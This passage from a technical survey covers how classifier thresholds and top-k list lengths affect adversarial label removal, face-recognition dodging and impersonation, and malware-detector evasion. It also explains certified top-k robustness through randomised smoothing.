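| 1,000,000 | 999 | 0.094% to 0.106% |

With fewer than 999 negatives, r is larger than n, so the rule sets the threshold to infinity and the system never reports the label. For a target of 5%, 10,000 negatives are plenty, because 499 of them score above the threshold and the range is 4.6% to 5.4%.

Wrong labels in the sample matter most at low false positive rates. If a few of the supposed negatives actually have the label, they will probably have some of the highest scores and raise the threshold, which makes the label easier to suppress.

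Yun and colleagues measured how much the false positive rate of an adversarial example detector varies with the sample of pictures used to set its threshold. The detector gives each picture a suspicion score based on inconsistencies between the layers of a network. The team aimed for a false positive rate of 5% on CIFAR-10 pictures. When they set the threshold with 100 pictures, the actual rate averaged 5.25%, with a standard deviation of 2.00 percentage points between samples. With 2,500 pictures, the standard deviation fell to 0.25 percentage points.

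Using a larger sample to set the threshold doesn't help if the detector is then used on a different kind of picture. When the threshold was set on ordinary pictures, the detector flagged 35.0% of harmless pictures with random noise and 78.8% of harmless pixelated pictures. Setting a new threshold on the same kind of pictures as those being tested brought both rates back to about 5%.

### Genuine matches and the equal error rate

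Systems that verify identity can also set the threshold using genuine scores, which come from comparing two recordings of the same person. Tapal and Bagley (2026) do this in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Neural Biomarker Identification Systems* for a system that recognises people by their brain waves. If the threshold is at the p-th percentile of the genuine scores, the system rejects at most p% of the genuine attempts in that sample. With 200 genuine scores and p = 10, about 20 fall below the threshold.

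This limits false rejections but not false acceptances. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the false rejection and false acceptance rates are equal. In four of Tapal and Bagley's eight sets of recordings, made while people watched images or imagined moving their hands, that threshold fell between the 4th and 8th percentiles. In the other four, made at rest, it fell between the 34th and 50th.

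Tapal and Bagley used the 10th percentile as their reference point for all eight. For the recordings at rest, this threshold is much lower than the one where the error rates are equal, so the system must accept about a third or more of impostors who alter nothing. Raising the threshold to the point where the rates are equal would reject 34% to 50% of genuine users.

The two kinds of error can do different amounts of harm even when their rates are equal. If the equal error rate is 5% and there are 1,000 genuine attempts for every impostor's attempt, the system turns away 1,000 genuine users for every impostor it accepts. The equal error rate is useful for comparing systems, but as a threshold rule it suits only operators who find this trade-off worthwhile.

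### One threshold, many thresholds or a fixed k

A multi-label classifier's scores may not be comparable between labels. Suppose "dog" scores 0.3 when a dog is present and 0.1 otherwise, while "person" scores 0.9 when a person is present and 0.6 otherwise. A picture of a dog alone gets 0.3 for "dog" and 0.6 for "person". Any single threshold low enough to include "dog" also wrongly includes "person", and a top-1 list contains only "person". Separate thresholds of 0.2 for "dog" and 0.75 for "person" give the correct labels for every picture.

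According to *A Unified View of Multi-Label Performance Measures* (Wu and Zhou, 2017), the operator should set one threshold per label if the classifier ranks pictures correctly for each label, as in this example. If it ranks the labels correctly within each picture, the threshold can vary by picture instead.

*Fast Threshold Optimization for Multi-Label Audio Tagging Using Surrogate Gradient Learning* (Pellegrini and Masquelier, 2021) reports a gain from setting a separate threshold for each label. On AudioSet, a collection of sound recordings with 527 possible tags, separate thresholds raised micro-F1 to 54.9%, from 50.7% with a single compromise threshold. They reached 56.7% on the data used to tune them, so part of the apparent gain on that data came from fitting chance patterns. Lipton and colleagues warn of the same problem for rare labels, where a threshold can look best in a sample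 by luck.

The output rules differ most on pictures with no true label or with many.

| Rule | No true label | Many true labels |
|---|---|---|
| Default of 0.5 | Often an empty list | Reports the labels that score at least 0.5 and misses the rest |
| One tuned threshold | Empty list, or wrong labels whose scores tend to run high | Can report all, but tends to miss labels whose scores run low |
| Per-label thresholds | Empty list, or a few wrong labels from a large label set | Can report all, including labels whose scores run low |
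| Fixed k | Always k wrong labels | Reports at most k |

Small error rates add up when the label set is large. If a classifier has 1,000 labels and each threshold allows an FPR of 1%, a picture with no true label gets ten wrong labels on average. To reduce this to one wrong label per ten pictures, the operator needs an FPR of 0.01% for each label and at least 9,999 known negatives to set each threshold.

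Sometimes the product determines the list length k, as when a page has room for five suggestions. In other cases a budget determines it, as when a hospital can afford to test only a certain number of possible diagnoses. Lorieul, Joly and Shasha (2021), in *Classification Under Ambiguity*, compare a fixed k with a threshold that gives the same number of labels on average, for pictures with exactly one true label. If missing the true label carries a penalty of 1 and each reported label carries a penalty of λ, adding a label with probability p changes the expected penalty by λ − p. The list with the lowest expected penalty therefore contains every label with a probability above λ, which is a threshold rule.

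Suppose a classifier's highest probabilities are 0.97 and 0.01 for a clear picture, and 0.30, 0.28, 0.25 and 0.17 for a blurred one. A top-2 list contains the true label with probability 0.98 for the clear picture and 0.58 for the blurred one, an average of 0.78. A threshold of 0.2 also gives four labels in total, one for the clear picture and three for the blurred one, but raises the average to 0.90. Lorieul and colleagues prove that thresholding is never worse than a fixed k if the probabilities are exact.

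*Cardinality-Aware Set Prediction and Top-k Classification* (Cortes, Mohri and colleagues, 2024) instead trains a second model to choose k for each picture by minimising the error plus λ times the logarithm of the list's length. With λ = 0.05, adding a second label is worthwhile if it has at least a 3.5% chance of being the true one, and adding a fifth if it has at least a 1.1% chance. In *Top-k Classification and Cardinality-Aware Prediction* (2024), choosing k this way took about half as many labels as a fixed k to reach 98% accuracy on three datasets of small pictures, and two thirds as many to reach 95% on ImageNet.

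(Conformal prediction, another threshold method, aims for a stated probability that the list contains the true label.)

When the list length k depends on the picture, an attacker can also remove a label by shortening the list. If a perturbation causes the model that chooses k to rate a difficult picture as easy, the list may shrink from five labels to two. A true label in third place would then be left out, even though its rank had not fallen.

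### What the choice does to attacks

Raising the threshold makes a true label easier to remove and a false label harder to insert. Any perturbation that raises a false label's score to 0.5 also raises it past 0.3, so the smallest perturbation that inserts the label cannot get smaller as the threshold rises.

The next table shows how far the logit must move to remove a true label with a sigmoid score of 0.95 or to insert a wrong label with a score of 0.02.

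| Threshold | Drop needed to remove the true label | Rise needed to insert the wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.14 | 1.69 |
| 0.5 | 2.94 | 3.89 |
| 0.9 | 0.75 | 6.09 |

The threshold's distances from the two labels' logits always add up to about 6.84, the gap between those logits, so moving the threshold only shifts protection from one label to the other. To protect both, the operator needs a classifier that separates the labels more widely or whose logits are harder for an attacker to change.

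Lengthening a top-k list has the same effect as lowering a threshold. In the desk photograph, the logits are 4.0 for the mouse, 3.5 for the keyboard, 2.0 for the desk, 0.5 for the telephone and −2.0 for the strawberry. The attacker in this example can change only one of them.

| k | Drop needed to remove the mouse | Rise needed to insert the strawberry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 5.5 |
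| 3 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 6.0 | 2.5 |

On a top-k list, inserting the strawberry also pushes out whichever label was in last place.

With a separate threshold for each label, an operator can choose whether to make that label harder to hide or harder to insert. A photo service might use 0.1 for "gory", where hiding the label is the main danger, and 0.9 for a label that leads to an automatic ban, where an attacker might want to insert it into someone else's picture. Even if nobody attacks, the low threshold sends more harmless pictures to the moderators.

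### Allowing for the share of attacks

Yun and colleagues choose a threshold with attackers in mind. Their detector rejects pictures whose suspicion score is above the threshold, so an attacker has to change the classifier's answer while keeping the score below it. A lower threshold makes this harder, but the detector then also rejects more ordinary pictures.

They measure two success rates for the classifier and detector together. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered pictures that the classifier labels correctly and the detector lets through. Robust accuracy is the share of attacked pictures that the classifier still labels correctly or the detector rejects. If a share q of all pictures are attacks, the overall accuracy is

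(1 − q) · clean accuracy + q · robust accuracy

The table gives their results on CIFAR-10 under FGSM, the single-step attack, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

| FPR | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Product of the two | Overall accuracy if 1% are attacks | Overall accuracy if 50% are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 91.77% | 71.43% | 65.55% | 91.57% | 81.60% |
| 5% | 88.53% | 91.54% | 81.04% | 88.56% | 90.04% |
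| 10% | 84.60% | 97.26% | 82.28% | 84.73% | 90.93% |
| 15% | 80.34% | 98.64% | 79.25% | 80.52% | 89.49% |

When an operator doesn't know how common attacks are, Yun and colleagues maximise the product of clean and robust accuracy, because overall accuracy can't fall below it for any q. This gives an FPR of 10%. If the operator assumes that at most 1% of pictures are attacks, their criterion gives an FPR of 1%. Raising the FPR from 1% to 10% increases robust accuracy by 26 percentage points but lowers clean accuracy by 7 points, and the loss outweighs the gain when 99 of every 100 pictures are ordinary.

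The product is a needlessly loose guarantee. Overall accuracy is a weighted average of the two rates, so its minimum over all q is the lower of them. That minimum is 88.53% at an FPR of 5% and 84.60% at 10%, so an FPR of 5% gives the best guarantee when q is unknown.

The formula also shows how common attacks must be before a stricter detector is more accurate overall. Of the rates in the table, 1% gives the highest overall accuracy when up to about 14% of pictures are attacks, 5% when about 14% to 41% are, and 10% when about 41% to 76% are.

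In these figures, a successful attack counts as no worse than an error on an ordinary picture. If 1% of pictures are attacks but each successful one does more than about 16 times as much harm as an ordinary error, an FPR of 5% leads to less total harm than an FPR of 1%. An operator therefore needs to estimate how much harm a successful attack does as well as how often attacks occur.

FGSM does not account for the detector, so it overstates robust accuracy. When Yun and colleagues used a 50-step attack that also lowered the suspicion score, robust accuracy at an FPR of 5% was 21% to 23%. Against the strongest version of that attack, it was 26% at an FPR of 10% and 44% at an FPR of 25%. Multiplying these by the clean accuracies gives about 22% and 32%, so the product rule would now select the detector that rejects a quarter of ordinary pictures.

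## How the choice of threshold changes reported attack success

Researchers who measure score suppression also have to choose a threshold, which affects the success rates they report. The clearest evidence comes from face recognition, where two research teams in 2026 scored the same altered photographs at several thresholds.

A face recogniser turns each photograph into a list of numbers and matches two photographs if the cosine similarity of their lists reaches a threshold. The similarity is 1 for identical photographs and usually close to 0 for different people. The false-accept rate (FAR) is the share of pairs of photographs of different people that the system matches. A dodging attack alters a photograph so that its similarity to the same person's other images falls below the threshold. An impersonation attack raises its similarity to another person's images above the threshold.

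### The same pictures at three false-accept rates

In *How Private is Private?*, Wei, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested twelve methods of altering faces so that machines can't identify them. They applied each method to 99,928 photographs and counted a success when the recogniser no longer matched the altered photograph with its original. They set the thresholds using three million pairs of photographs of different people. The table shows the success rates of TIP-IM, a method from 2021 that adds a small perturbation.

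| Recogniser | FAR 1 in 100 | FAR 1 in 1,000 | FAR 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaFace | 75.9% | 86.8% | 93.3% |
| ArcFace | 93.0% | 97.0% | 98.7% |

A lower FAR requires a higher threshold, so a system that allows fewer false matches is easier to dodge. AdaFace still recognised 24.1% of the photographs at the loosest setting but only 6.7% of the same photographs at the strictest.

The next table uses the combined score of three recognisers, with thresholds of 0.172, 0.247 and 0.316. The average similarities are calculated from the privacy scores that Wei and colleagues report.

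| Method | Average similarity to the original | FAR 1 in 100 | FAR 1 in 1,000 | FAR 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIP-IM | 0.01 | 85.6% | 93.0% | 96.7% |
| CIAGAN | 0.10 | 83.9% | 95.9% | 98.7% |
| Chameleon | 0.52 | 18.8% | 27.0% | 35.1% |
| WeakenDiff | 0.56 | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| MI-FGSM | 0.73 | 7.7% | 8.0% | 8.4% |

CIAGAN, which replaces the face with a generated one, dodges less often than TIP-IM at the highest FAR but more often at the two lower ones. Chameleon's success rate almost doubles from the first setting to the last. The rate for MI-FGSM hardly changes, because moving the threshold affects only the photographs that score between the old and new values, and only 0.7% of MI-FGSM's photographs score between 0.172 and 0.316.

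### Ten methods and four constants

Many papers on face privacy don't set their own thresholds. Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026), in *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, examined thirteen methods published since 2021 and found that ten use the same four constants, one for each of four recognisers. The constants first appear in code from July 2021, whose developers labelled them as thresholds for a FAR of 1%. The developers of seven later methods copied them into their code to six decimal places, and the papers on two more methods quote them. None of these papers explains how the constants were calculated.

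A threshold is valid only for photographs prepared in the same way as those used to set it. A deployed system normally finds the face, locates five landmarks such as the eyes, rotates and scales the face into a standard position, and crops it. Most of the thirteen methods instead feed the recogniser the whole photograph or a box around the face.

To check the constants, Parlayıcı and colleagues took 500 unaltered portraits from the FFHQ collection and prepared them both ways. The portraits form 500 × 499 / 2 = 124,750 pairs, and the correct threshold for a FAR of 1% is the similarity that 1% of the pairs exceed.

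| Recogniser | Inherited constant | Correct threshold, aligned crops | Correct threshold, whole images | Actual FAR of the constant, aligned crops | Actual FAR of the constant, whole images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IR152 | 0.167 | 0.179 | 0.202 | 1.41% | 2.32% |
| IRSE50 | 0.241 | 0.271 | 0.311 | 1.82% | 3.67% |
| FaceNet | 0.409 | 0.467 | 0.483 | 2.04% | 2.38% |
| MobileFace | 0.302 | 0.288 | 0.402 | 0.79% | 5.36% |

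The constants are roughly right for aligned crops, where the actual rate is between 0.8% and 2.0% instead of the nominal 1%, but on whole images the rate is between 2.3% and 5.4%. Whole photographs of different people often have similar backgrounds and framing, which raises their similarity, so the threshold has to be higher to hold the rate at 1%.

The number of pairs makes the calibration look more precise than it is. Each portrait belongs to 499 pairs, so the pairs are not independent and the real sample size is 500. FFHQ also doesn't record who is in each picture, so Parlayıcı and colleagues repeated the test with one photograph each of 500 people whose identities were known. The constants gave a FAR of 0.5% to 2.0% on aligned crops and 1.5% to 8.9% on whole images. The difference was clear for three recognisers but could be chance for FaceNet.

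A newly calculated threshold can be wrong in the same way. On three newer recognisers, thresholds that gave a FAR of 1% on aligned crops gave FARs of 2.6% to 8.9% on boxes around the face. Four of the thirteen methods use such boxes.

### Opposite errors for dodging and impersonation

A threshold that is too low makes dodging look less successful and impersonation look more successful. For whole images on MobileFace, the inherited constant is 0.302 and the correct threshold is 0.402. An altered photograph with a similarity of 0.35 to the person it shows would count as a failed dodge at 0.302 but a successful one at 0.402. A photograph with a similarity of 0.35 to the person it is meant to impersonate would count as a success at 0.302 but a failure at 0.402.

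Parlayıcı and colleagues ran AMT-GAN and DiffAM, two published impersonation methods that add digital make-up to a face, and scored the results at both thresholds. With the correct thresholds for whole images, AMT-GAN's success rate fell from 30.2% to 14.1% and DiffAM's from 31.6% to 14.7%. These rates come from their own runs of the released code and are not corrections of the published results. DiffAM's paper reports 75.79%, and Parlayıcı and colleagues could explain only a small part of the difference between that figure and their own.

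The wrong threshold can also make an effect appear where none exists. With the inherited constants as thresholds, switching from whole images to aligned crops seemed to cut AMT-GAN's success rate from 30.2% to 17.4%. With the correct threshold for each image preparation, the rate fell from 14.1% to 12.8%, a difference small enough to be chance. For dodging, the constants made a real effect look smaller. The same switch lowered MI-FGSM's success rate by 19.3 percentage points with the constants and by 30.5 with the correct thresholds.

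Results that cite the same threshold may not be comparable. Two papers tested AMT-GAN on the same dataset and cited the same four thresholds, but one reports a success rate of 77.0% on IRSE50 and the other reports 53.3%. Neither paper documents the choice that caused the difference.

### When many thresholds fit the same false-accept rate

Sometimes a wide range of thresholds meets the same target FAR. Parlayıcı and colleagues sent 300 pairs of photographs of different people to the face-comparison function of Amazon's Rekognition, which returns similarity scores from 0 to 100. No pair scored above 10, so every threshold from 10 to 90 had a measured FAR of zero. With only 300 pairs, the true rate could be as high as 1.2%.

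The test used about 100 altered photographs. The last column shows results for a version of MI-FGSM that computes the perturbation through the alignment step in about half of its iterations, chosen at random, and on the whole image in the others.

| Threshold | MI-FGSM | MI-FGSM with alignment |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 9% |
| 50 | 5% | 38% |
| 80 | 8% | 54% |
| 90 | 13% | 65% |

A researcher could report a success rate of 9% or 65% for the same photographs, with a measured FAR of zero in both cases. AWS documents 80 as the threshold for a match, so 54% is the most relevant figure for a customer who follows that advice. Other customers may use different thresholds, so it is better to report the whole range, as Parlayıcı and colleagues do.

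### Why success rates saturate

Even with correct thresholds, the difference between two success rates is a poor measure of how much a change in the test matters. Success rates can't go below 0% or above 100%, so the same change in similarity has little effect on the rate when an attack almost always fails or almost always succeeds.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the similarities of a set of altered photographs form a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1. Preparing the photographs differently raises every similarity by 0.04, but the threshold stays the same.

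| Average similarity before the change | Dodging success before | Dodging success after | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 above the threshold | 2.3% | 0.8% | 1.5 |
| At the threshold | 50.0% | 34.5% | 15.5 |
| 0.2 below the threshold | 97.7% | 94.5% | 3.2 |

The fall in the success rate varies about tenfold, although every photograph's similarity changed by the same amount.

Parlayıcı and colleagues found this pattern when they ran MI-FGSM with different perturbation budgets. They scored each altered photograph both as a whole image and as an aligned crop.

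| ℓ∞ budget | Success on whole images | Fall on aligned crops, in points | Average rise in similarity on aligned crops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 3.2% | 2.7 | 0.030 |
| 12/255 | 25.2% | 11.0 | 0.037 |
| 16/255 | 59.6% | 22.2 | 0.037 |
| 21/255 | 84.5% | 20.1 | 0.034 |
| 26/255 | 93.2% | 10.7 | 0.032 |
| 32/255 | 96.3% | 5.2 | 0.028 |

The largest fall in success is 8.2 times the smallest, but the largest rise in similarity is only 1.34 times the smallest. As a share of the original success rate, the fall varies even more, from 82% at the smallest budget to 5% at the largest. A statement such as "alignment removes half of the protection" therefore means little without the budget.

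### A measure without a threshold

Parlayıcı and colleagues propose measuring the change in similarity directly. Let τ be the threshold and s the similarity between an altered photograph and its unaltered original, both for one way of preparing the pictures. The margin

m = τ − s

is positive when dodging succeeds. Switching from whole images to aligned crops changes the margin by

Δm = (τ_aligned − τ_whole) − (s_aligned − s_whole)

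Part of this change has nothing to do with the attack. An unaltered photograph has a similarity of 1 to itself under both preparations, so its margin changes by τ_aligned − τ_whole. Subtracting that from Δm removes both thresholds and leaves

Δcos = s_whole − s_aligned

A negative value means that the altered photograph resembles its original more closely after alignment, so a test on whole images overstates the protection.

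For example, suppose a photograph's similarity on MobileFace is 0.30 as a whole image and 0.40 as an aligned crop. With the correct thresholds of 0.402 and 0.288, the margin goes from 0.102 to −0.112, a change of −0.214. The lower threshold accounts for −0.114 of this change and the higher similarity for −0.10.

A later researcher who recalculates the thresholds doesn't have to recompute the average change in similarity, which can also show effects that success rates can't. On three newer recognisers, alignment cut MI-FGSM's success rate from 40.9% to 1.9%, a fall of 38.9 points before rounding. On the four older ones, the rate fell by 30.5 points. Judged by these falls, the effect seems only slightly larger on the newer recognisers, but the rate there could not have fallen by more than the 40.9 points it started at. The average change in similarity was 2.2 times as large on the newer recognisers,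 at −0.239 compared with −0.109.

However, averages over several recognisers can mislead. For their own attack, which concentrates the perturbation on the face, Parlayıcı and colleagues report an average change 10.7 times as large on the newer recognisers as on the older ones. The ratio is this large mostly because the change on MobileFace, one of the four older recognisers, was +0.136, which almost cancelled the negative changes on the other three. Without MobileFace, the ratio is about 2.3.

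The derivation also depends on comparing each photograph with its own original. If the system instead compares it with a different photograph of the same person, an unaltered photograph no longer has a similarity of 1, and alignment may change that similarity too. The researcher then has to measure this change on unaltered photographs and subtract it.

The main limit of reporting a change in similarity, which Parlayıcı and colleagues acknowledge, is that it doesn't give an error rate without a threshold and a population. A person who wants to know whether a system will recognise them therefore needs the attack's success rate. In Wei and colleagues' results, WeakenDiff lowers the average similarity to 0.56 and MI-FGSM only to 0.73, but MI-FGSM dodges more often at all three false-accept rates. This is probably because WeakenDiff lowers most photographs' scores moderately and leaves them above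 the threshold, while MI-FGSM pushes a small share of scores far below it.

### Searching a gallery instead of checking one pair

Some systems compare a photograph with a gallery of many people and return the k most similar entries. Dodging such a system means keeping the person's own entries out of the top k, which is label removal with identities as labels. According to Parlayıcı and colleagues, LowKey, a privacy method from 2021, was evaluated this way for k = 1 and k = 50. Protego, from 2026, also reports how often a search finds the person, without using a threshold.

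Scoring by rank avoids the problem of an inherited threshold, but makes the result depend on the size of the gallery. Suppose a person's entry has similarity s to the altered photograph and the gallery contains N strangers. If a threshold at s would have a false-accept rate of FAR(s), about N · FAR(s) strangers score higher, so the person's rank is about

1 + N · FAR(s)

If FAR(s) is 0.1%, the person will usually still rank first among 100 strangers, but about 1,001st among a million. The same photograph therefore fails as an attack in the first gallery and succeeds in the second for any k up to about 1,000. Removing someone from the top k is roughly equivalent to pushing their similarity below a threshold with a FAR of k/N. For k = 50, that FAR is 1% in a gallery of 5,000 strangers and 0.05% in one of 100,000. As with the interest class rank, one rank per picture gives the result for every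 k, but only for that gallery.

Parlayıcı and colleagues tested a case between these two, in which the system compares a photograph with up to nine others of one person and accepts if any of them matches. Each extra comparison adds a chance of a false match, so the threshold has to rise with the number of photographs. If each comparison had an independent 1% chance of a false match, nine would have a combined chance of 8.6%. For IR152 on whole images, the threshold rose from 0.228 with one photograph to 0.322 with nine.

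The next table gives MI-FGSM's success rates for 142 people, averaged over the four older recognisers.

| Comparison and preparation | FAR 10% | FAR 5% | FAR 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own original, whole images | 43.5% | 52.3% | 74.7% |
| Own original, aligned crops | 14.7% | 20.5% | 37.2% |
| Other photographs, whole images | 77.1% | 84.5% | 92.1% |
| Other photographs, aligned crops | 42.8% | 50.3% | 64.6% |

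The success rate for the same altered photographs ranges from 14.7% to 92.1%, depending on these choices. The rates are higher when the altered photographs are compared with other photographs of the same person, but this may not be entirely due to the attack, because a system sometimes fails to match two unaltered photographs of the same person. Such failures don't show up when a photograph is compared with its own original.

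### Comparing classifiers with different detection rates

Setting two classifiers to the same false-positive rate (FPR) doesn't make their attack success rates comparable. Researchers usually attack only the inputs a classifier detects, and two classifiers with the same FPR can detect different inputs.

Suppose two malware detectors have the same false positive rate and receive 100 malicious programs. Detector A finds 90 of them, and detector B finds only the 50 most obvious of those 90. An attack then hides 27 programs from A and 10 from B. All 27 are among the 40 that only A found. The attack succeeds on 30% of the programs A found and 20% of those B found, so B seems more robust. On the 50 programs that both found, however, the success rate is 0% against A and 20% against B.

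To compare nine detectors fairly, Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, attack only the programs that all nine detect before the attack. The weakest detector therefore largely determines which programs remain, and those tend to be the easiest to detect. Between 54 and 541 programs remained, depending on the month and the false positive rate. With 54 programs, a single one changes the success rate by almost two percentage points.

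Results on the common set also don't show how many programs a detector misses without any attack. One defence in the study cut the success rate of an attack on program files from about 13% to 3%, but reduced the detection rate for unaltered malware by at least 32%. Li and colleagues report that rate separately. The same approach would work for label removal, where a researcher can compare classifiers on pictures whose target label every classifier lists before the attack.

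*Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* shows how much the miss rate before an attack can matter for a single classifier. In this study, Košťál and Jureček (2026) altered tens of thousands of malicious programs. In one of their two collections, the classifier missed 92.5% of the altered versions, but it had already missed 57.9% of the originals. Of the 18,750 programs it had detected, 98.4% escaped after the alterations, while 3,001 that it had missed became detectable.

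Košťál and Jureček used a classifier threshold of 0.871, taken from results for a model trained on 2017 data, where it was meant to keep the FPR below 0.1%. They applied it to a model trained on 2018 data without measuring the FPR again, and they warn that the rate may be above 0.1%.

### What a report should state

These cases suggest five things that a report on label removal or score suppression should state:

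1. The aim, including what counts as success and what the researcher compares the altered picture with. Results for dodging and impersonation belong in separate tables.
2. The value of k or the threshold as a number, along with how the researcher prepared the pictures and computed the scores. For a gallery search, this includes the number of people and photographs.
3. The calibration data, including its source, the number of independent pictures or people, and the FPR measured on pictures prepared in the same way as the attacked ones.
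4. The perturbation budget and its norm, preferably with results at several budgets so that readers can see where the success rate saturates.
5. The error rates without an attack at the same k or threshold, including how often the target label is already missing.

In *STYLEAT*, a paper on defending face recognisers, Shapira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) assume a fixed false positive rate, such as 1%. They judge a defence by the share of genuine matches that survive an attack and by its accuracy on unaltered pictures.

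Researchers could also publish each picture's scores before and after the attack. An operator with a different threshold could then calculate the success rate for their own system without running the attack again.

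## Guarantees that a label stays in the top k

When an attack fails to remove a label, a stronger attack may still succeed. For example, kFool needed larger perturbations after adversarial training, but that doesn't show that other attacks would need them too. A certified radius guarantees that no perturbation below that size can remove the label, whatever method the attacker uses. For large image classifiers, researchers often obtain such radii by randomised smoothing, which replaces a single prediction with a vote over many noisy copies of the image.

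### A vote over noisy copies

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, turn any classifier, which they call the base classifier, into a smoothed one:

1. Make many copies of the picture and add random noise to every colour value. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ.
2. Let the base classifier choose one label for each copy.
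3. Rank the labels by their share of the votes.

A perturbation shifts all the noisy copies by the same amount. If the noise is much larger than the shift, the shifted copies are hard to tell from the unshifted ones, so the vote can't change much.

Let Φ(z) be the probability that a standard bell curve gives a value below z, and let Φ⁻¹ be the inverse function. If a label has the vote share p, an ℓ2 perturbation of size r can't lower that share below Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ) or raise it above Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r/σ). The top label A therefore stays ahead of the runner-up B for every perturbation smaller than

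R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Suppose σ is 0.5 and the vote shares are 0.5 for A, 0.2 for B, 0.2 for C and 0.1 for D. Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.2) is −0.84, so R is 0.25 × 0.84 = 0.21. A perturbation of that size could lower A's share to 0.34 and raise B's to 0.34.

The next table gives Cohen and colleagues' results on ImageNet. Certified accuracy is the share of test images whose true label provably stays first within the given radius.

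| ℓ2 radius | Noise σ | Certified accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 37% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 12% | 44% |

More noise makes larger radii possible but obscures more of the image, so the classifier makes more mistakes even without an attack. Certified accuracy was 19% at a radius of 2, the perturbation limit in many of the GSBA^K tests.

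### Why the rivals' votes count together

*Certified Robustness for Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations via Randomized Smoothing* (Jia, Cao and colleagues, 2019) extended the guarantee from the top label to the top k. A label leaves the top k only if k others overtake it, so the proof has to limit the vote shares of its k strongest rivals.

In the example, A leaves the top two only if B and C both overtake it. Bounding each rival's share of the votes separately gives a radius of 0.21 again, because a perturbation of that size could raise either one to 0.34. But the same perturbation can't raise both that far. B and C start with a combined 0.4 of the votes, which it can raise only to 0.57. At least one of them therefore has 0.28 or less, while A still has at least 0.34.

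The theorem uses this argument for every group size. Take the k largest rival shares and let S_t be the sum of the t smallest among them. The certified radius R is the solution of

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − R/σ) = min over t from 1 to k of Φ(Φ⁻¹(S_t) + R/σ) / t

The left side is the lowest share A can have. The right side is an upper bound on the share of the weakest of the k rivals, which can't exceed the average share of any group of them. For the four labels in the example, this gives the following radii.

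| k | Radius, rivals limited separately | Radius, rivals combined | Lowest share of A at the combined radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.25 |

A simpler guarantee needs only A's own share. Vote shares sum to one, so, as with softmax scores, a label with a share above 1/(k+1) can't be outside the top k. The certified radius is therefore at least

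σ · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(1/(k+1)))

For a label with half the votes and σ = 0.5, this is 0.48 for a top-five list and 0.67 for a top-ten list.

Jia and colleagues estimate a neural network's vote shares from 100,000 noisy copies of the input, because the exact shares can't be computed. They use a lower confidence limit for the true label's share and upper limits for the rivals' shares. All the limits hold at once with at least 99.9% probability. The equation has no closed-form solution for k above 1, so they find R by binary search.

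The radius is tight, meaning that no larger one can be proved from the limits on the vote shares alone. If those limits are consistent with shares that sum to one, then for any larger perturbation there is a base classifier that fits them but whose votes don't keep the label in the top k. The classifier in use may be much more robust than that worst case, so a perturbation just beyond the radius won't necessarily remove the label.

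With σ = 0.5, ResNet-50 had the following certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5.

| List | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|
| Top 1 | 46.6% |
| Top 3 | 57.8% |
| Top 5 | 62.8% |

For comparison, the long Carlini–Wagner search needed perturbations with an average ℓ2 size of 0.52 to put a randomly chosen label first on an ordinary ResNet-50. The guarantee therefore covers perturbations of a size that matters in practice, but more than a third of the pictures have no top-five guarantee at that radius, including pictures whose true label is missing from the smoothed classifier's top five even without an attack.

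### Keeping at least e true labels

For a long time, defences for multi-label classifiers had no proofs. Melacci and co-authors found that an attacker can break their defence by using the same knowledge about related labels that it relies on, as Jia, Qu and Gong (2022) point out in *MultiGuard*. MultiGuard applies smoothing to multi-label classifiers. The base classifier returns k′ labels for each noisy copy of the input, and the smoothed classifier reports the k labels that appear most often.

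The guarantee is that, for every perturbation of ℓ2 size R or less,

number of true labels in the top-k list ≥ e

If a list of three contains fewer than two true labels, it contains at least two wrong ones, which both rank above the second-best true label. Proving that the second-best true label always ranks above the second-best wrong one therefore guarantees at least two true labels in the list (e = 2). In general, to guarantee e true labels in the top k, the e-th best true label has to rank above the (k − e + 1)-th best wrong label.

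When e equals the number of true labels, an attacker can't remove any of them. When e is 1, at least one stays, but the attacker may still be able to remove the one an operator needs, so the operator has to certify that label separately.

MultiGuard's main advance is to combine the limits for several true labels as well as for several wrong ones. If a picture shows a person and a dog, one perturbation could hide the person and another could hide the dog, but there may be no single perturbation that hides both. Certifying each label separately does not account for that possibility.

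Jia, Qu and Gong tested MultiGuard on 500 pictures from PASCAL VOC 2007, using an ASL classifier trained on noisy pictures. They set σ and R to 0.5, k to 3 and k′ to 1, and drew 1,000 noisy copies per picture. Certified precision is e/k, and certified recall is e divided by the number of true labels. Both are averaged over the pictures.

| Method | Certified precision | Certified recall | Certified F1 |
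|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 theorem, one true label at a time | 24.3% | 51.6% | 33.0% |
| MultiGuard without combined limits | 23.6% | 48.8% | 31.8% |
| MultiGuard | 31.3% | 66.4% | 42.6% |

MultiGuard's entire advantage came from the combined limits. On average, it guaranteed 0.94 true labels per picture, compared with 0.73 when the 2019 theorem certified each label separately. Its precision looks low partly because precision on a list of three labels can't exceed 33.3% when a picture has only one true label.

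Increasing k raised certified recall, because a longer list can hold more true labels. Letting the base classifier return more labels per copy improved the results when there was no attack, but made the guarantees weaken faster as R grew.

### Changes confined to a few pixels or a patch

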